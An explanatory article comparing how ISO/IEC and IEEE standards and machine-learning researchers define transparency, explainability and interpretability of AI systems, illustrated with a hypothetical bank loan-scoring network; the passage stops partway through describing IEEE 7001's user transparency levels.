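# Transparency, explainability and interpretability: what the words mean in AI standards and in machine-learning research

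## Technical standards, opaque models and three overlapping words

Transparency, explainability and interpretability are properties that people ask for in artificial-intelligence systems when they want to know what a system is, how it works or why it produced a certain output. Standards committees, regulators, companies and machine-learning researchers use the three words differently, so the same system can count as transparent, explainable and interpretable under one document and as none of these under another.

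Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a neural network, a kind of program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to past data rather than from rules a person wrote. The bank publishes a description of its data, the network's error rates and its known limits, and sends each rejected applicant a letter naming the factors that weighed most. ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, use "transparency" to mean that appropriate information reaches the people concerned, and "explainability" to mean that people can understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. By those definitions, the bank can fairly call its system transparent and explainable, and anyone who uses "interpretability" as another name for ISO and IEC's "explainability" would also call it interpretable. A researcher who reserves all three words for models whose own workings a person can follow would accept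 the same facts about the system but reject all three words, because nobody at the bank can follow how the network gets from an application to a score.

### Who writes technical standards

A technical standard is a document in which a committee sets common rules, guidelines or characteristics for a product or activity. ISO describes the aim as "the optimum degree of order in a particular context". Companies follow standards voluntarily unless a law, regulator or contract requires them to.

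The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have national standards bodies as members, and each country has one vote, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *AI Overview*. Their AI standards are written by SC 42, a subcommittee of JTC 1, the two organisations' joint committee on information technology. The decision to create SC 42 dates from 2017, and the subcommittee first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The American National Standards Institute provides its secretariat, and ISO lists the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International and the engineers' association IEEE among the organisations in liaison with it.

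SC 42 works by consensus. Part 1 of the *ISO/IEC Directives* (ISO/IEC, 2026), which sets out the procedural rules, defines this as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned, and adds that it "need not imply unanimity". An ISO/IEC definition is therefore good evidence of what wording a large and mixed group of national delegations will accept, but it is no evidence that the word refers to a single thing.

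The process is also slow. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42 agreed in October 2020 to hold a vote on a new project on "objectives and methods for explainability". The document came out almost five years later, in September 2025, and by then the committee had added "interpretability" to the title. SC 42 put a taxonomy of transparency to a separate vote in October 2021, so it was already treating transparency and explainability as separate topics.

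The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publishes its own standards through the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA). Working groups write the drafts. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, a Standards Committee supervises each project from start to finish and maintains the text after approval. People participate as individuals or on behalf of companies and other entities, not in national delegations.

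JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is drafting standards to support the EU's AI Act. Products that follow such a standard can be presumed to comply with the law. SC 42 appointed a representative to JTC 21 in 2021 and later set up a group to look for projects that the two committees could develop jointly, so wording from one committee's standards can end up in the other's.

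### Six kinds of document and their force

People call all of these publications "standards", but the obligations in them differ a good deal. The table lists the ISO/IEC types as ISO/IEC and ISO describe them, and the IEEE types as IEEE SA classifies them.

| Document | What the committee may put in it | What conformity involves |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC International Standard | Rules, guidelines or characteristics, including requirements | Meeting every requirement |
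| ISO/IEC Technical Specification | The same, on a subject still under development | Meeting whatever requirements it contains |
| ISO/IEC Technical Report | Information only, such as a survey or the state of the art | Nothing: there are no requirements to meet |
| IEEE standard | Mandatory requirements, marked by "shall" | Following every "shall" |
| IEEE recommended practice | Procedures that IEEE prefers, marked by "should" | Following advice that leaves room to depart from it |
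| IEEE guide | Alternative approaches, marked by "may" | Choosing among them |

"Mandatory" here applies only to those who claim conformity. IEEE SA explains "shall" as marking what a user must do to conform to the standard, so a company that never claims conformity has no obligation under it. No company can fail to conform to a Technical Report, because ISO and IEC forbid their committees to put requirements, recommendations or even permissions in one. A developer who announces that a product "follows ISO guidance on explainability" therefore tells customers very little unless the developer also names the document and its type.

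International Standards also have special status under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. The WTO has six principles for deciding whether a standard is international. The first is "transparency", which here describes how a committee works. So standards-writers were already using the word in another sense before they applied it to AI.

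ISO/IEC (2025) published the document that SC 42 began in 2020 as TS 6254, a Technical Specification. Its title begins *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* and names both machine-learning models and AI systems. A committee chooses this type of document when a subject is still developing or when agreement on an International Standard is not yet possible. Publication requires approval by two thirds of the national members voting, whereas a Technical Report requires only a simple majority. ISO/IEC allow competing Technical Specifications with different technical solutions, as long as none conflicts with an existing International Standard. The committee must review a first edition within five years. TS 6254 is therefore provisional, although it is the fullest treatment of explainability that ISO and IEC have issued.

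### What a definition does for an auditor

ISO/IEC standards have a clause near the front headed "Terms and definitions". In TS 6254, this clause has thirty entries and begins with the words "For the purposes of this document", so the committee claims to define the terms only for that document. The committee took several entries from earlier standards, naming each source and noting any change of wording. The most important source is ISO/IEC 22989, the International Standard on AI concepts and terminology.

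The clause matters because requirements elsewhere depend on it. Suppose that a standard contained the requirement "The system shall be transparent", and that the bank hired an auditor to check its loan system against it. If transparency is defined as information reaching the people concerned, the auditor asks for the documentation and for proof that applicants and staff received it, and the bank passes. If transparency is defined as having a model whose workings a person can follow, the documentation is irrelevant. The auditor has to test whether someone can follow the model, and the bank fails.

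A definition can also be too vague for auditors to apply consistently. The phrase "appropriate information" does not specify what is appropriate, so without a list or threshold from another source, two competent auditors may reach opposite verdicts on the same file. A definition based on what an audience can comprehend has a similar problem unless someone specifies the audience and how to test its comprehension.

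### The system and the model inside it

Part of the confusion is over what the words describe. ISO/IEC define an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs, such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions, for objectives that humans set. A model is a component of such a system. In machine learning, it is the component with parameters, adjustable numbers that a training procedure has fitted to data.

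In the bank's case the system starts with an application form. Software converts the answers into numerical features, perhaps adding a credit record from a database, and the network turns those features into a score. A manager has set a cut-off below which the bank refuses the loan, and another piece of software writes the letter. Only the score comes from the model. Someone who understood the network completely might still not know why the bank refused an applicant, if the reason was that the manager raised the cut-off last week. Equally, a clear account of the form, the cut-off and the appeals procedure may not explain the score. TS 6254 allows for both cases. It notes that a system's behaviour may come from its models or from the interaction between them, and that the features a model receives need not match what the user typed.

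TS 6254 defines transparency and explainability as properties of a system. It defines "intrinsic interpretability" as a property of a model, meaning that the model's own structure or content contains its decision process in intelligible form. If a standards-writer calls a system explainable and a researcher replies that the model is not interpretable, both may be right, because one is describing the system and the other the model.

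### Why holding every parameter is not enough

Some models are easy to understand. A bank could compute a score as twice the applicant's years in their current job minus three times the number of missed payments. An applicant with five years and two missed payments scores 10 − 6 = 4. One fewer missed payment would add three points to any applicant's score. A person can explain in words what each of the two parameters means.

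A neural network uses arithmetic that is hardly more difficult, in far greater quantity. It passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer computes

h = f(Wx + b)

where x is the list of numbers coming in, W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, f is a simple function such as "replace negative numbers with zero", and h is the list that goes on to the next layer. The weights and offsets are the parameters. Training starts from random values, measures the error at the output, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to that error, and nudges every weight so as to reduce it. The procedure repeats this a great many times. It selects for low error, and nothing in it favours weights that a person could read.

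Anyone who has the finished parameters can recompute any of the network's outputs step by step, but they have no description of what each parameter is for, because no one wrote one. One obstacle to working it out is the number of parameters. A person reading one per second, day and night, would need about 32 years to get through a billion, and large language models have many billions. A worse obstacle is that a single weight means little alone. Its effect depends on the weights before and after it and on the particular input, so there is no longer a single answer to how much one missed payment affects the output. A weight's position within a layer also carries no information, since an engineer can swap two units in the layer, together with the weights that lead into and out of them, without changing any output.

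In a note to its definition of intrinsic interpretability, ISO/IEC TS 6254 likewise states that access is insufficient without an ability to understand, and that a structure of millions of parameters usually can't be understood. It also separates two conditions that people confuse under the name "black box": a *closed box*, where an outsider can obtain only the outputs, and an *opaque box*, where the model or system lacks intrinsic interpretability regardless of who examines it. Releasing a network's weights for anyone to download opens a closed box but leaves it just as opaque. If the bank keeps the two-parameter loan score on a private server, the score is closed to applicants, though staff can still understand it. TS 6254 accepts "black box" as a synonym for both conditions, which is a good reason not to use the phrase in a requirement.

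### "Terminological inconsistency"

ISO/IEC TS 6254 states in its introduction that the field "is suffering from a certain terminological inconsistency". It attributes this to the many communities working on the problem, which discuss the same methods under the names "explainability", "interpretability" and sometimes "transparency".

Their remedy is to use "explainability" as an umbrella term and list methods under it, so that a company facing a legal requirement "labelled one way or another" can find something suitable. They concede that their concept is wider than some existing uses and narrower than others, that it leaves out transparency and AI literacy, and that "some circles" call the same concept interpretability and give explainability another meaning. This works well enough for an engineer looking for a technique. It is less helpful to someone who has to find out what a particular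 regulator or researcher meant by the word, because the umbrella term hides differences in meaning.

ISO and IEC link transparency to information for the people concerned, and explainability to an audience's understanding of reasons. An IEEE standard grades transparency in levels, separately for each kind of audience. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, associates each of the three words with a different question. Among machine-learning researchers, one school holds that interpretability is a property of the model itself, whose structure people must be able to read. Others accept opaque models and explain them after training, by analysing them from outside or from within. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the computation a trained network performs, and test their account by intervening in the network.

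People disagree about two substantive questions as well as the vocabulary: whether an explanation must state what actually caused the output, and who has to understand it. The bank's letter raises both. Its reason for refusing the loan may be sound but have played no part in the network's score. An applicant may also understand the whole letter, even though an engineer would learn nothing about the network from it.

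## The ISO/IEC definitions: information for stakeholders

ISO and IEC published four documents between 2020 and 2025 that deal with transparency, explainability or interpretability, and the meanings of these words vary between documents. TR 24028, a Technical Report on trustworthiness, came out in 2020, followed by ISO/IEC 22989, the terminology standard, in 2022. TS 6254, on explainability, came out in September 2025, and ISO/IEC 12792, on transparency, two months later. Both 2025 documents cite ISO/IEC 22989 as part of their own requirements, so its older definitions remain in use alongside the newer ones.

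The meaning of "stakeholder" hardly changes. ISO and IEC use the word for anyone who can affect a decision, is affected by it, or believes they are affected by it. For the bank with the loan-scoring network, stakeholders include the manager who sets the cut-off, the applicant, the financial regulator, and a neighbour who suspects the bank of giving lower scores to people on his street. ISO and IEC define transparency by the information stakeholders receive.

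### TR 24028: three words in use, none defined

TR 24028 surveys what can make an AI system more or less trustworthy. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reproduces it unchanged as an Indian standard. TR 24028 defines 49 terms, but transparency, explainability and interpretability are not among them. In the definitions, transparency appears only in a note that lists it as a characteristic of trustworthiness, along with reliability, security and privacy. ISO and IEC define trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, so transparency is one of the things an organisation should be able to demonstrate to outsiders.

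In the body of the report, ISO and IEC describe transparency as opening the data, features, models, algorithms, training methods and quality checks to outside inspection. They add two expectations that have little to do with information and do not appear in the later definitions. A transparent system would ideally behave repeatably, and privacy law can require it to accept an affected person's request for a human to intervene in the decision.

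Inspecting models and algorithms seems close to what machine-learning researchers mean by transparency, but in TR 24028 the explanation that accompanies the inspection depends on who is inspecting. A trained expert needs only a short statement of which model the developers chose and how they selected its variables. For a layperson, TR 24028 describes an introductory course in AI as essential, along with an explanation of how a decision tree works (a model that reaches its answer through a branching series of simple tests). A bank is unlikely to provide such a course to rejected applicants, so in practice specialists have to do this kind of inspection, and the public needs a different kind of information.

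The report's account of the opposite property, opaqueness, is more useful than its account of transparency. A model can be technically opaque because people cannot easily interpret its decision procedure. A system can also be opaque because outsiders do not know what data went into it, or because the organisation running it does not disclose practices such as how it collects data or uses the model's results. ISO and IEC conclude that undisclosed practices can make a system opaque to its users even when its model is interpretable. If the bank replaced its network with the two-parameter score and published the formula, the system would still be opaque to applicants as long as the bank concealed how it set the cut-off.

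ISO and IEC treat explainability as a component of transparency and call it insufficient by itself. A full account would also cover how the organisation gathers data, audits itself and consults the people affected. ISO and IEC even call explainability "a sub-form of corporate transparency", within corporate social responsibility. On that description, the bank's explanation of a refused loan is part of how it accounts for its conduct, as are its statements about suppliers or emissions.

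TR 24028 sorts technical methods by when engineers apply them: before modelling, to understand the data; during modelling, to build models that are "inherently interpretable"; and after modelling, to explain the decisions of models that are not. Here, "interpretable" describes a model whose workings people can follow, as it would for a machine-learning researcher. Elsewhere in the report, ISO and IEC also refer to interpretable and non-interpretable systems, but they do not define the term.

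They also distinguish an ex-ante explanation, which describes a system's general properties before people use it, from an ex-post explanation, which describes what played a role in a particular result. The bank's published description is an ex-ante explanation, and its letter is an ex-post one. According to TR 24028, a system cannot be transparent without access to ex-post explanation, so a bank that published an excellent description but sent no letters would not have a transparent system. Two years later, ISO and IEC defined transparency less strictly, without mentioning explanations of individual results.

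How much explanation a system needs is judged case by case. More is needed where the system uses sensitive personal data, where failures have serious consequences or where results strongly affect someone's welfare. Where people expect a high level of explainability, ISO and IEC consider a non-interpretable system unsuitable if it yields no meaningful causal explanation, which is one of three modes of explanation that the report distinguishes. But a Technical Report cannot contain requirements, so an auditor could not fail the bank under the report for using such a system.

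TR 24028 also names three properties for judging explanations. "Continuity" means that two applicants with nearly identical records should get nearly identical explanations. "Consistency" means that if engineers change the model so that missed payments count for more, the explanation must not give missed payments less importance than before. "Selectivity" means that deleting the feature the explanation ranks highest should change the output sharply. The bank's engineers could quickly measure all three without asking applicants whether the letter made sense.

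### ISO/IEC 22989: important factors and appropriate information

*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) is a vocabulary for other committees to use. The European standards bodies adopted the text unchanged in June 2023, so its definitions are also European terminology.

ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, restates the definition of explainability in its *Policy Principles for Enabling Transparency of AI Systems*. A system is explainable if it can express the "important factors influencing" its results in a form that humans can understand. The explanation should answer "why" without arguing that the system took the best possible course.

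In this definition, "express" means that the system has to produce something, such as a letter or a display. "Important factors" means that the bank may leave out minor factors and need not state how the important ones combine. "Influencing" is a causal word, so if the letter names a short employment history and the network gave it no weight, the letter does not meet the definition, however sensible the reason sounds. "Humans" is the least specific term. It could mean the applicant, a loan officer or the engineer who trained the network, and a sentence that one of them understands may be useless to another. The proviso about the best course means that the bank does not have to defend its lending policy every time it explains a refusal.

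ISO/IEC 22989 defines transparency separately for organisations and for systems. A system is transparent if appropriate information about it is "made available" to relevant stakeholders. The notes to the definition, which ISO and IEC later carried over into TS 6254, give features, performance, limitations, components, design choices and assumptions, data sources and labelling protocols as examples, so leaving one out is not a breach. According to another note, disclosing the wrong information can violate security, privacy or confidentiality requirements. The word "appropriate" can therefore justify withholding information as well as publishing it.

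These definitions don't require anyone to understand the information. Under 22989, the bank could post a technical dossier on its website that no applicant can follow and still argue that the system is transparent, provided the dossier was appropriate for applicants. The definitions also don't mention the model's internal workings. "Components" could include the network, but stating that the system contains one would be enough.

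The part of 22989 on trustworthiness has separate subclauses for explainability, predictability, transparency, robustness, reliability, resilience, controllability, and bias and fairness, but none for interpretability. ITI notes that people often use "interpretability" interchangeably with "explainability" and adopts the ISO term for consistency. On the same page, however, it offers a "helpful conceptual distinction" in which explainability is more about the "how" and interpretability more about the cause of a decision. A few lines earlier, it told policymakers that explainability answers the question "why". Someone who wants to know why the network refused a loan could therefore cite that page in support of either word.

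Amendments have not changed the definitions so far. ISO/IEC put a draft of Amendment 1, on generative AI, to a vote from August to November 2025. The draft adds terms such as "foundation model", "large language model" and "prompt", all in the groups on AI in general, machine learning, neural networks and language processing. It adds none to the group on trustworthiness, which includes transparency. The European catalogue lists March 2027 as the publication date for the European version of the amendment. Work on an ISO/IEC Amendment 2 began in October 2025.

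### TS 6254: a given audience and its reasons

TS 6254 takes its definitions of stakeholder, AI system and machine learning from 22989, but it gives a new definition of explainability, under which a system is explainable if it lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for its behaviour. The entry cites no earlier standard, though entries around it do. ISO and IEC have therefore published two definitions of explainability, one in 22989, an International Standard, and the other in TS 6254, a Technical Specification that refers readers to 22989.

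The most visible change is in the audience. Under 22989, the factors only had to be in a form that "humans" can understand. Under TS 6254, anyone who claims that a system is explainable must also say to whom. The bank's letter might refer to "credit utilisation", the share of available credit that a borrower has drawn. Credit analysts would understand the term but many applicants would not, so the system would be explainable to analysts but not to those applicants. Under the 2022 wording, the bank could have called the system explainable because analysts understood the letter.

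The 2025 definition also no longer requires a system to "express" anything. In a note, ISO/IEC point out that explainability methods can enable interpretations as well as produce explanations. Suppose that the bank went back to the two-parameter score, posted the formula in the staff room and wrote no letters. This system doesn't clearly "express" anything, so it fits the 2022 definition badly. It fits the 2025 definition well, at least for the staff, because they can work out the reasons for any score by reading the formula.

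The definitions also differ in what is to be explained, which is the system's results in 22989 and its behaviour in TS 6254. The March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) defines behaviour broadly, to include a single decision, a preference for one option over another, a relationship among several decisions, and a statistical property of all the decisions a system makes, including future ones. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her is asking about behaviour, and so is a regulator who asks why the bank refuses twice as many people in one district as in the next. Letters that accurately explain individual refusals may not answer the regulator's question.

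The draft also replaced "factors" with "reasons". A reason can be either a rationale, on which the system based its decision, or a justification, which would be enough to choose that decision whether or not it played any part. The draft definition is therefore stricter about the audience than the one in 22989, but looser about causes, since 22989 refers to factors "influencing" the results.

How much the umbrella term covers is plain from the methods in TS 6254. There are four families:

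- Empirical analysis studies a system's performance, for example by sorting its errors into types or by ablation, which means removing a part and measuring what changes.
- Post hoc interpretation analyses a model after training.
- Inherently interpretable components include what ISO and IEC call legible models, meaningful models and models with explicit knowledge.
- Architecture- and task-driven methods build explanatory material into the design, for instance by splitting a task into steps or by having the system generate a rationale along with its answer.

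TS 6254's explainability methods include both building readable models and explaining unreadable ones after the fact, though some researchers who use these methods would reject the name. Merely tabulating the network's errors also counts. By itself, the statement "we applied explainability methods in line with TS 6254" therefore conveys almost nothing, because it can be true of a system that no applicant, loan officer or engineer can follow.

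### Closed boxes, opaque boxes and what counts as intelligible

TS 6254 defines a "closed box" as a system to which access is restricted, and an "opaque box" as one that a person cannot understand even with full access. The draft labelled the first "access" and the second "explainability", and an auditor would test for each differently. The auditor can tell whether a box is closed by checking what the bank's software interface lets a person retrieve, which a contract or a password can quickly change. Testing for opacity requires full access and then a person who tries to follow the model.

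Many commercial systems are both closed and opaque. A tester who can only submit applications and read the scores cannot be certain whether the model is a neural network or a simple formula. Erratic scores may come from a complicated model or from a simple one that uses a feature the tester doesn't know about, and the tester would have to inspect the model to find out which.

The split also narrows the word "opaque". In TR 24028 a system could be opaque because of its model, its undisclosed data or its operator's undisclosed practices. In TS 6254 a system is opaque only if its model is unintelligible, and undisclosed data and practices count as failures of transparency. This is tidier, but "transparent" and "opaque" are no longer opposites. A system can be both if the bank thoroughly documents a network that remains unintelligible.

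The published wording contains a slip. ISO/IEC define an "opaque box" as an AI system, or a model inside one, that lacks intrinsic interpretability, but they define intrinsic interpretability as a property of a model. Under a literal reading, no system can have this property, so every system is opaque, even one that only prints the result of a two-parameter formula. The sensible reading is that a system is opaque if the models that drive its decisions are opaque.

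A model is intrinsically interpretable only if both its criteria and its decision process are in an intelligible form. The ISO/IEC draft describes a decision process as the steps and criteria by which a system analyses an input and chooses among the possible outcomes. Knowing the criteria alone is therefore not enough. For example, staff who have a list of the ten features that the bank's network receives still do not know how it computes a score from them.

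The definition doesn't specify an audience, although ISO and IEC had just required one for explainability. Their note rules out most structures with millions of parameters, and a structure with two parameters is clearly intelligible. A decision tree with four thousand branches falls somewhere between. A specialist with a week might trace all of it, while a loan officer on the phone with an applicant could trace only the path that applies. An auditor would have to decide who must understand the structure, and in how much time, before applying the definition.

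### Explanation, interpretation and behavioural accuracy

ISO and IEC distinguish explanation from interpretation more sharply than everyday English does. In the March 2025 draft, an explanation is the result of expressing a reason so that humans can understand it, and an interpretation is the result of a human having understood one. The letter is therefore an explanation, and what the applicant believes after reading it is an interpretation. The published text refers to both entries by the same numbers as the draft.

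An explanation and an interpretation can each exist without the other. If the applicant throws the letter away unread, there is an explanation but no interpretation. A loan officer who reads the two-parameter formula and sees why a score came out at 4 has formed an interpretation, although nobody explained anything. The ISO/IEC definitions allow for this by accepting interpretations drawn directly from observation. The definition of explainability is concerned with interpretations, which the word "explainable" tends to hide. A bank can therefore produce and archive a million explanations without any evidence about the interpretations people formed.

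A local explanation or interpretation concerns a single prediction, and a global one concerns how the model generally arrives at its predictions. "Your three missed payments lowered your score" is local. "The model relies mostly on missed payments, time in job and outstanding debt" is global. An applicant cannot infer from the first how the bank treats other applicants, or from the second which of the three factors led to her rejection. TS 6254 has a separate entry for post hoc explanations, which come from analysing a model after training, and notes that people can also use them on readable models.

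The draft has a term for testing an explanation against a system's record. "Behavioural accuracy" is the fit between the outcomes to which an explanation leads and the decisions that the system actually makes. The definition contains no formula, but a natural way to apply it is

behavioural accuracy = (cases where the explanation predicts the actual decision) ÷ (all cases tested)

Suppose the bank tells its staff that the network refuses anyone with more than two missed payments. An auditor applies this rule to 1,000 past applications and finds that it matches the network's decision in 94 per cent of them. How good that result is depends on how often the bank refuses. If it turned down 900 of the 1,000, the rule "refuse everybody" would score 90 per cent while explaining nothing, and the missed-payments rule would only reduce the mismatches from 100 to 60. The draft definition sets no threshold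 and no baseline, so a developer can make a weak explanation look strong by quoting only the percentage.

Behavioural accuracy is also limited because it compares only outcomes. If applicants who miss payments tend to rely on their overdrafts, a network that used only overdraft data could give the same result as the missed-payments rule almost every time.

"Simulatability", the last entry in the draft's list, is the ability of humans to take the information provided and apply the criteria in their heads to get the output. The two-parameter score is easy to simulate this way. Staff can also apply the missed-payments rule in their heads, but they would get the wrong output for 60 of the 1,000 applications. ISO/IEC do not say whether "the output" may be wrong 6 per cent of the time, so it is unclear how simulatable the network is.

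### Made available, communicated, received

TS 6254 does not include transparency under its umbrella term, but still defines it. It uses the 22989 definition, except that information is "communicated" to stakeholders rather than "made available" to them. The March draft already had the new verb but cited 22989 as though quoting it unchanged. The published edition notes the modification.

ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), International Standard 12792, gives a third version. Its introduction describes transparency as the property that stakeholders "receive relevant information" about a system. This may be only a paraphrase, since the standard otherwise relies on the terms in 22989, but an auditor would still have to choose which version to check. If information only has to be available, as in the 2022 wording, the auditor just needs to find the dossier on the bank's website,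 so a company with a tight budget will prefer this version. If the bank has to communicate the information, the auditor needs a record that it sent something to applicants. If applicants have to receive it, the auditor needs some sign that it arrived.

ISO/IEC 12792 says the information should help stakeholders understand how a system is developed and deployed and how it can be used, so that a customer can judge whether it suits their situation and an auditor can assess whether it conforms to requirements. Transparency is meant to produce this understanding but doesn't require it. If the bank delivers relevant information and the applicant doesn't understand it, the bank has still been transparent. The hard part is then deciding which information is relevant to whom. The standard's taxonomy sorts the items by level (context, system, model and dataset) and describes how they bear on the objectives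 of different stakeholders. This gives two auditors a common list to work from, which the phrase "appropriate information" did not provide.

### The case for defining transparency by what people are told

There are good reasons to define transparency in terms of information for stakeholders. The definitions can still look evasive to someone who studies neural networks, because a developer can satisfy every version of them without anyone understanding the network.

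ISO and IEC definitions have to cover every kind of AI system. Under ISO/IEC 22989, these include neural networks, symbolic systems that apply explicit rules, and expert systems, which draw inferences from knowledge that human specialists supplied. A definition based on weights and layers would be meaningless for a rule-based system and would date quickly. But every system has a purpose, limits, data or knowledge that went into it, and somebody responsible for it, and people can be told about all of these.

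Most people affected by a system will never read its model, even if the model is readable. TR 24028 cites a joint initiative of the World Economic Forum and UNICEF that proposed rating symbols for toys containing AI, so that parents could judge them in a shop. Such a symbol gives no information about the network inside the toy, but it may be the only form of transparency a parent uses. A definition of transparency that excluded it would put researchers' needs ahead of parents'.

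Companies' main argument against disclosure is secrecy. ITI, which represents the firms that would have to disclose their source code, contends that forcing them to do so would endanger trade secrets and could help attackers manipulate a system, and that the code would not show how the system reached a decision anyway. The last point is right for neural networks, because their behaviour depends on the fitted weights, and the code that runs them is much the same whatever they have learned. But ITI's argument gives the bank no reason to withhold its error rates, the origin of its data or its rule for setting the cut-off. ITI also wants transparency requirements to apply only after deployment, so a regulator could not ask for any of this information before the system refuses its first applicant.

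The best argument for the ISO/IEC definition is the one in TR 24028 about organisations. If a definition covered only the model, the bank could install the two-parameter score, publish it, and have it certified as fully transparent while a manager quietly applied a higher cut-off to applicants from certain streets. Everything unfair about the system would fall outside the definition. ISO and IEC define transparency as information about the whole system, which at least includes the cut-off.

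This approach cannot reveal something that nobody knows. If the network has learned by itself to mark down certain streets, through some combination of features that stands in for the address, the bank will not disclose this in its documents, because the people who wrote them did not know. The regulator could receive complete and honest documents on time and still not find out. The ISO/IEC definition of transparency is better than one that covers only the model for holding an organisation to account for what it chose to do. But it helps people find out what a trained network is doing only if somebody has already looked inside the network or tested it, and it does not oblige anyone to do so.

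The table lists the definitions side by side. The checks in the last column are inferences from the wording, not requirements in the definitions.

| Term | Document | Definition in brief | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | TR 24028 (2020), description only | Data, models, algorithms and methods are open to outside inspection | Whether an outside inspector actually gets access |
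| Explainability | TR 24028 (2020), description only | A component of transparency that communicates understanding of a system and its results | Whether explanations exist both before use and for individual results |
| Explainability | ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | The system expresses the important factors behind its results in a form humans can understand | Whether the named factors change the result when someone alters them |
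| Transparency of a system | ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Appropriate information is available to relevant stakeholders | Whether the documents exist and each group can obtain them |
| Explainability | TS 6254 (2025) | A given audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour | Whether members of the named audience can state the reasons correctly |
| Transparency | TS 6254 (2025) | As in 22989, but the information is communicated | Records of what the organisation sent, and to whom |
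| Closed box | TS 6254 (2025) | Software access yields only the outputs | What the interface and access rights let a person retrieve |
| Opaque box | TS 6254 (2025) | Intrinsic interpretability is missing | Whether a reader with full access fails to follow the model |
| Intrinsic interpretability | TS 6254 (2025) | The model holds its criteria and decision process in intelligible form | Whether a specified reader can state both from the model alone |
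| Explanation | TS 6254 draft (March 2025) | A reason expressed so that humans can understand it | Whether the letter, chart or other product exists and is readable |
| Interpretation | TS 6254 draft (March 2025) | A human's understanding of a reason | What people say the reason was, compared with the reason itself |
| Behavioural accuracy | TS 6254 draft (March 2025) | Fit between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the actual decisions | The rate of agreement on past cases, against a simple baseline |
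| Simulatability | TS 6254 draft (March 2025) | Humans can apply the criteria mentally and obtain the output | Whether people given the information arrive at the system's output |
| Transparency | ISO/IEC 12792 (2025), introduction | Stakeholders receive relevant information about the system | Whether the items relevant to each group reached that group |

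## The IEEE and NIST definitions: levels, audiences and questions answered

IEEE 7001-2021, the IEEE standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, gives auditors a scale for rating a system, which the ISO/IEC definitions do not. It grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for each of five audiences. The standard was published in March 2022 and is free to read (IEEE, 2022). It covers robots and software such as chatbots and medical diagnosis systems, including systems that learn from data. IEEE partly justifies the standard with the example of a credit-scoring system that mistakenly denies someone a loan, so the bank's loan-scoring network is well within its scope.

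### Honest information about causes

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard as it stood in draft (the P marks an unfinished project). Under the draft's definition, transparency means that the system, or the people who designed it, pass information on to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, "relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behavior", and presented at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder.

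The published definition seems to be much the same as the draft. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes its opening words, which match the draft's. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, which describes an experiment with a robot built to follow the published standard, paraphrases the rest, including the reference to causes.

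Each of IEEE's conditions goes beyond ISO/IEC 22989, which requires only appropriate information. The technical dossier that no applicant can follow fails IEEE's definition because its form is not meaningful to applicants. A letter naming a factor that the network ignored also fails, because Winfield and colleagues count only information that is neither false nor deceptive. Under 22989, the system could be transparent despite such a letter.

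The condition about causes requires only information "relevant to" a cause, which need not state the cause itself. A manual explaining that missed payments generally lower the score is relevant to the cause of a refusal, even if an applicant can't learn from it why she was refused.

The definition also leaves a gap in who has to supply the information. Winfield and colleagues included designers because an AI system cannot be separated from the people and institutions around it, and they accept records of development decisions as a form of transparency. But the manager who raised the bank's cut-off last week may not be one of the system's designers. On a strict reading, the bank could then leave out that change, even though it best explains the refusal. ISO and IEC avoid this problem by not specifying where the information comes from.

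The draft defines explainability as the extent to which a system's internal state and decision-making are "accessible to non-expert stakeholders". Explainability is therefore the part of transparency that concerns people without technical training. If only credit analysts can follow the bank's account of its scores, the system is explainable to them under TS 6254 but not explainable under the draft IEEE definition. Winfield and colleagues mention interpretability as a related idea but do not define it.

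### Five audiences, and where the applicant fits

IEEE divides stakeholders into two non-expert groups and three expert ones:

- **Users** need a simple way to find out what the system is doing and why.
- **The wider public and bystanders** need to know that they are dealing with a machine and what data it collects about them.
- **Safety certifiers** need evidence of how the developer checked the system.
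- **Accident investigators** need to trace what happened before something went wrong.
- **Lawyers and expert witnesses** draw on what the other groups receive, and on evidence of how the company manages quality and ethical risk.

The groups are independent, so a high level for one implies nothing about the others.

It is less clear which group a rejected loan applicant belongs to, because the loan officer operates the bank's system. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) describes a worked example from the published standard in which clinicians are the end users of an AI system for medical diagnosis. If the bank reasons in the same way, the applicant is a member of the public. The levels that Winfield and colleagues describe for the public concern recognising the machine and knowing about its data collection, while the levels at which a system answers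 "why?" are for users.

### The user levels, one by one

Winfield and colleagues give a shortened version, for robots, of the draft standard's user levels, and Winikoff and colleagues summarise the user levels in the published standard. The two lists agree except at the highest level. The bank's two-parameter score shows what each level would involve for a loan officer.

Level 0 is no transparency. Level 1 is general information on how the system works, such as a user manual. In the published version, it also covers the data used, where relevant. The loan officer would get a document explaining that the score depends on time in the job and missed payments.

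At level 2 the same information becomes interactive, such as in a simulation where the officer can move a slider and watch the score change. Winfield and colleagues considered this more demanding than a manual but quite feasible with 2021 technology.

Level 3 is the first level that requires the system to explain a particular decision. The draft describes it as a "why did you just do that?" function, which explains the system's last action to the user in speech or on-screen text. An officer who asks about an applicant with five years in the job and two missed payments would learn that the years added ten points and the missed payments took away six, giving a score of 4.

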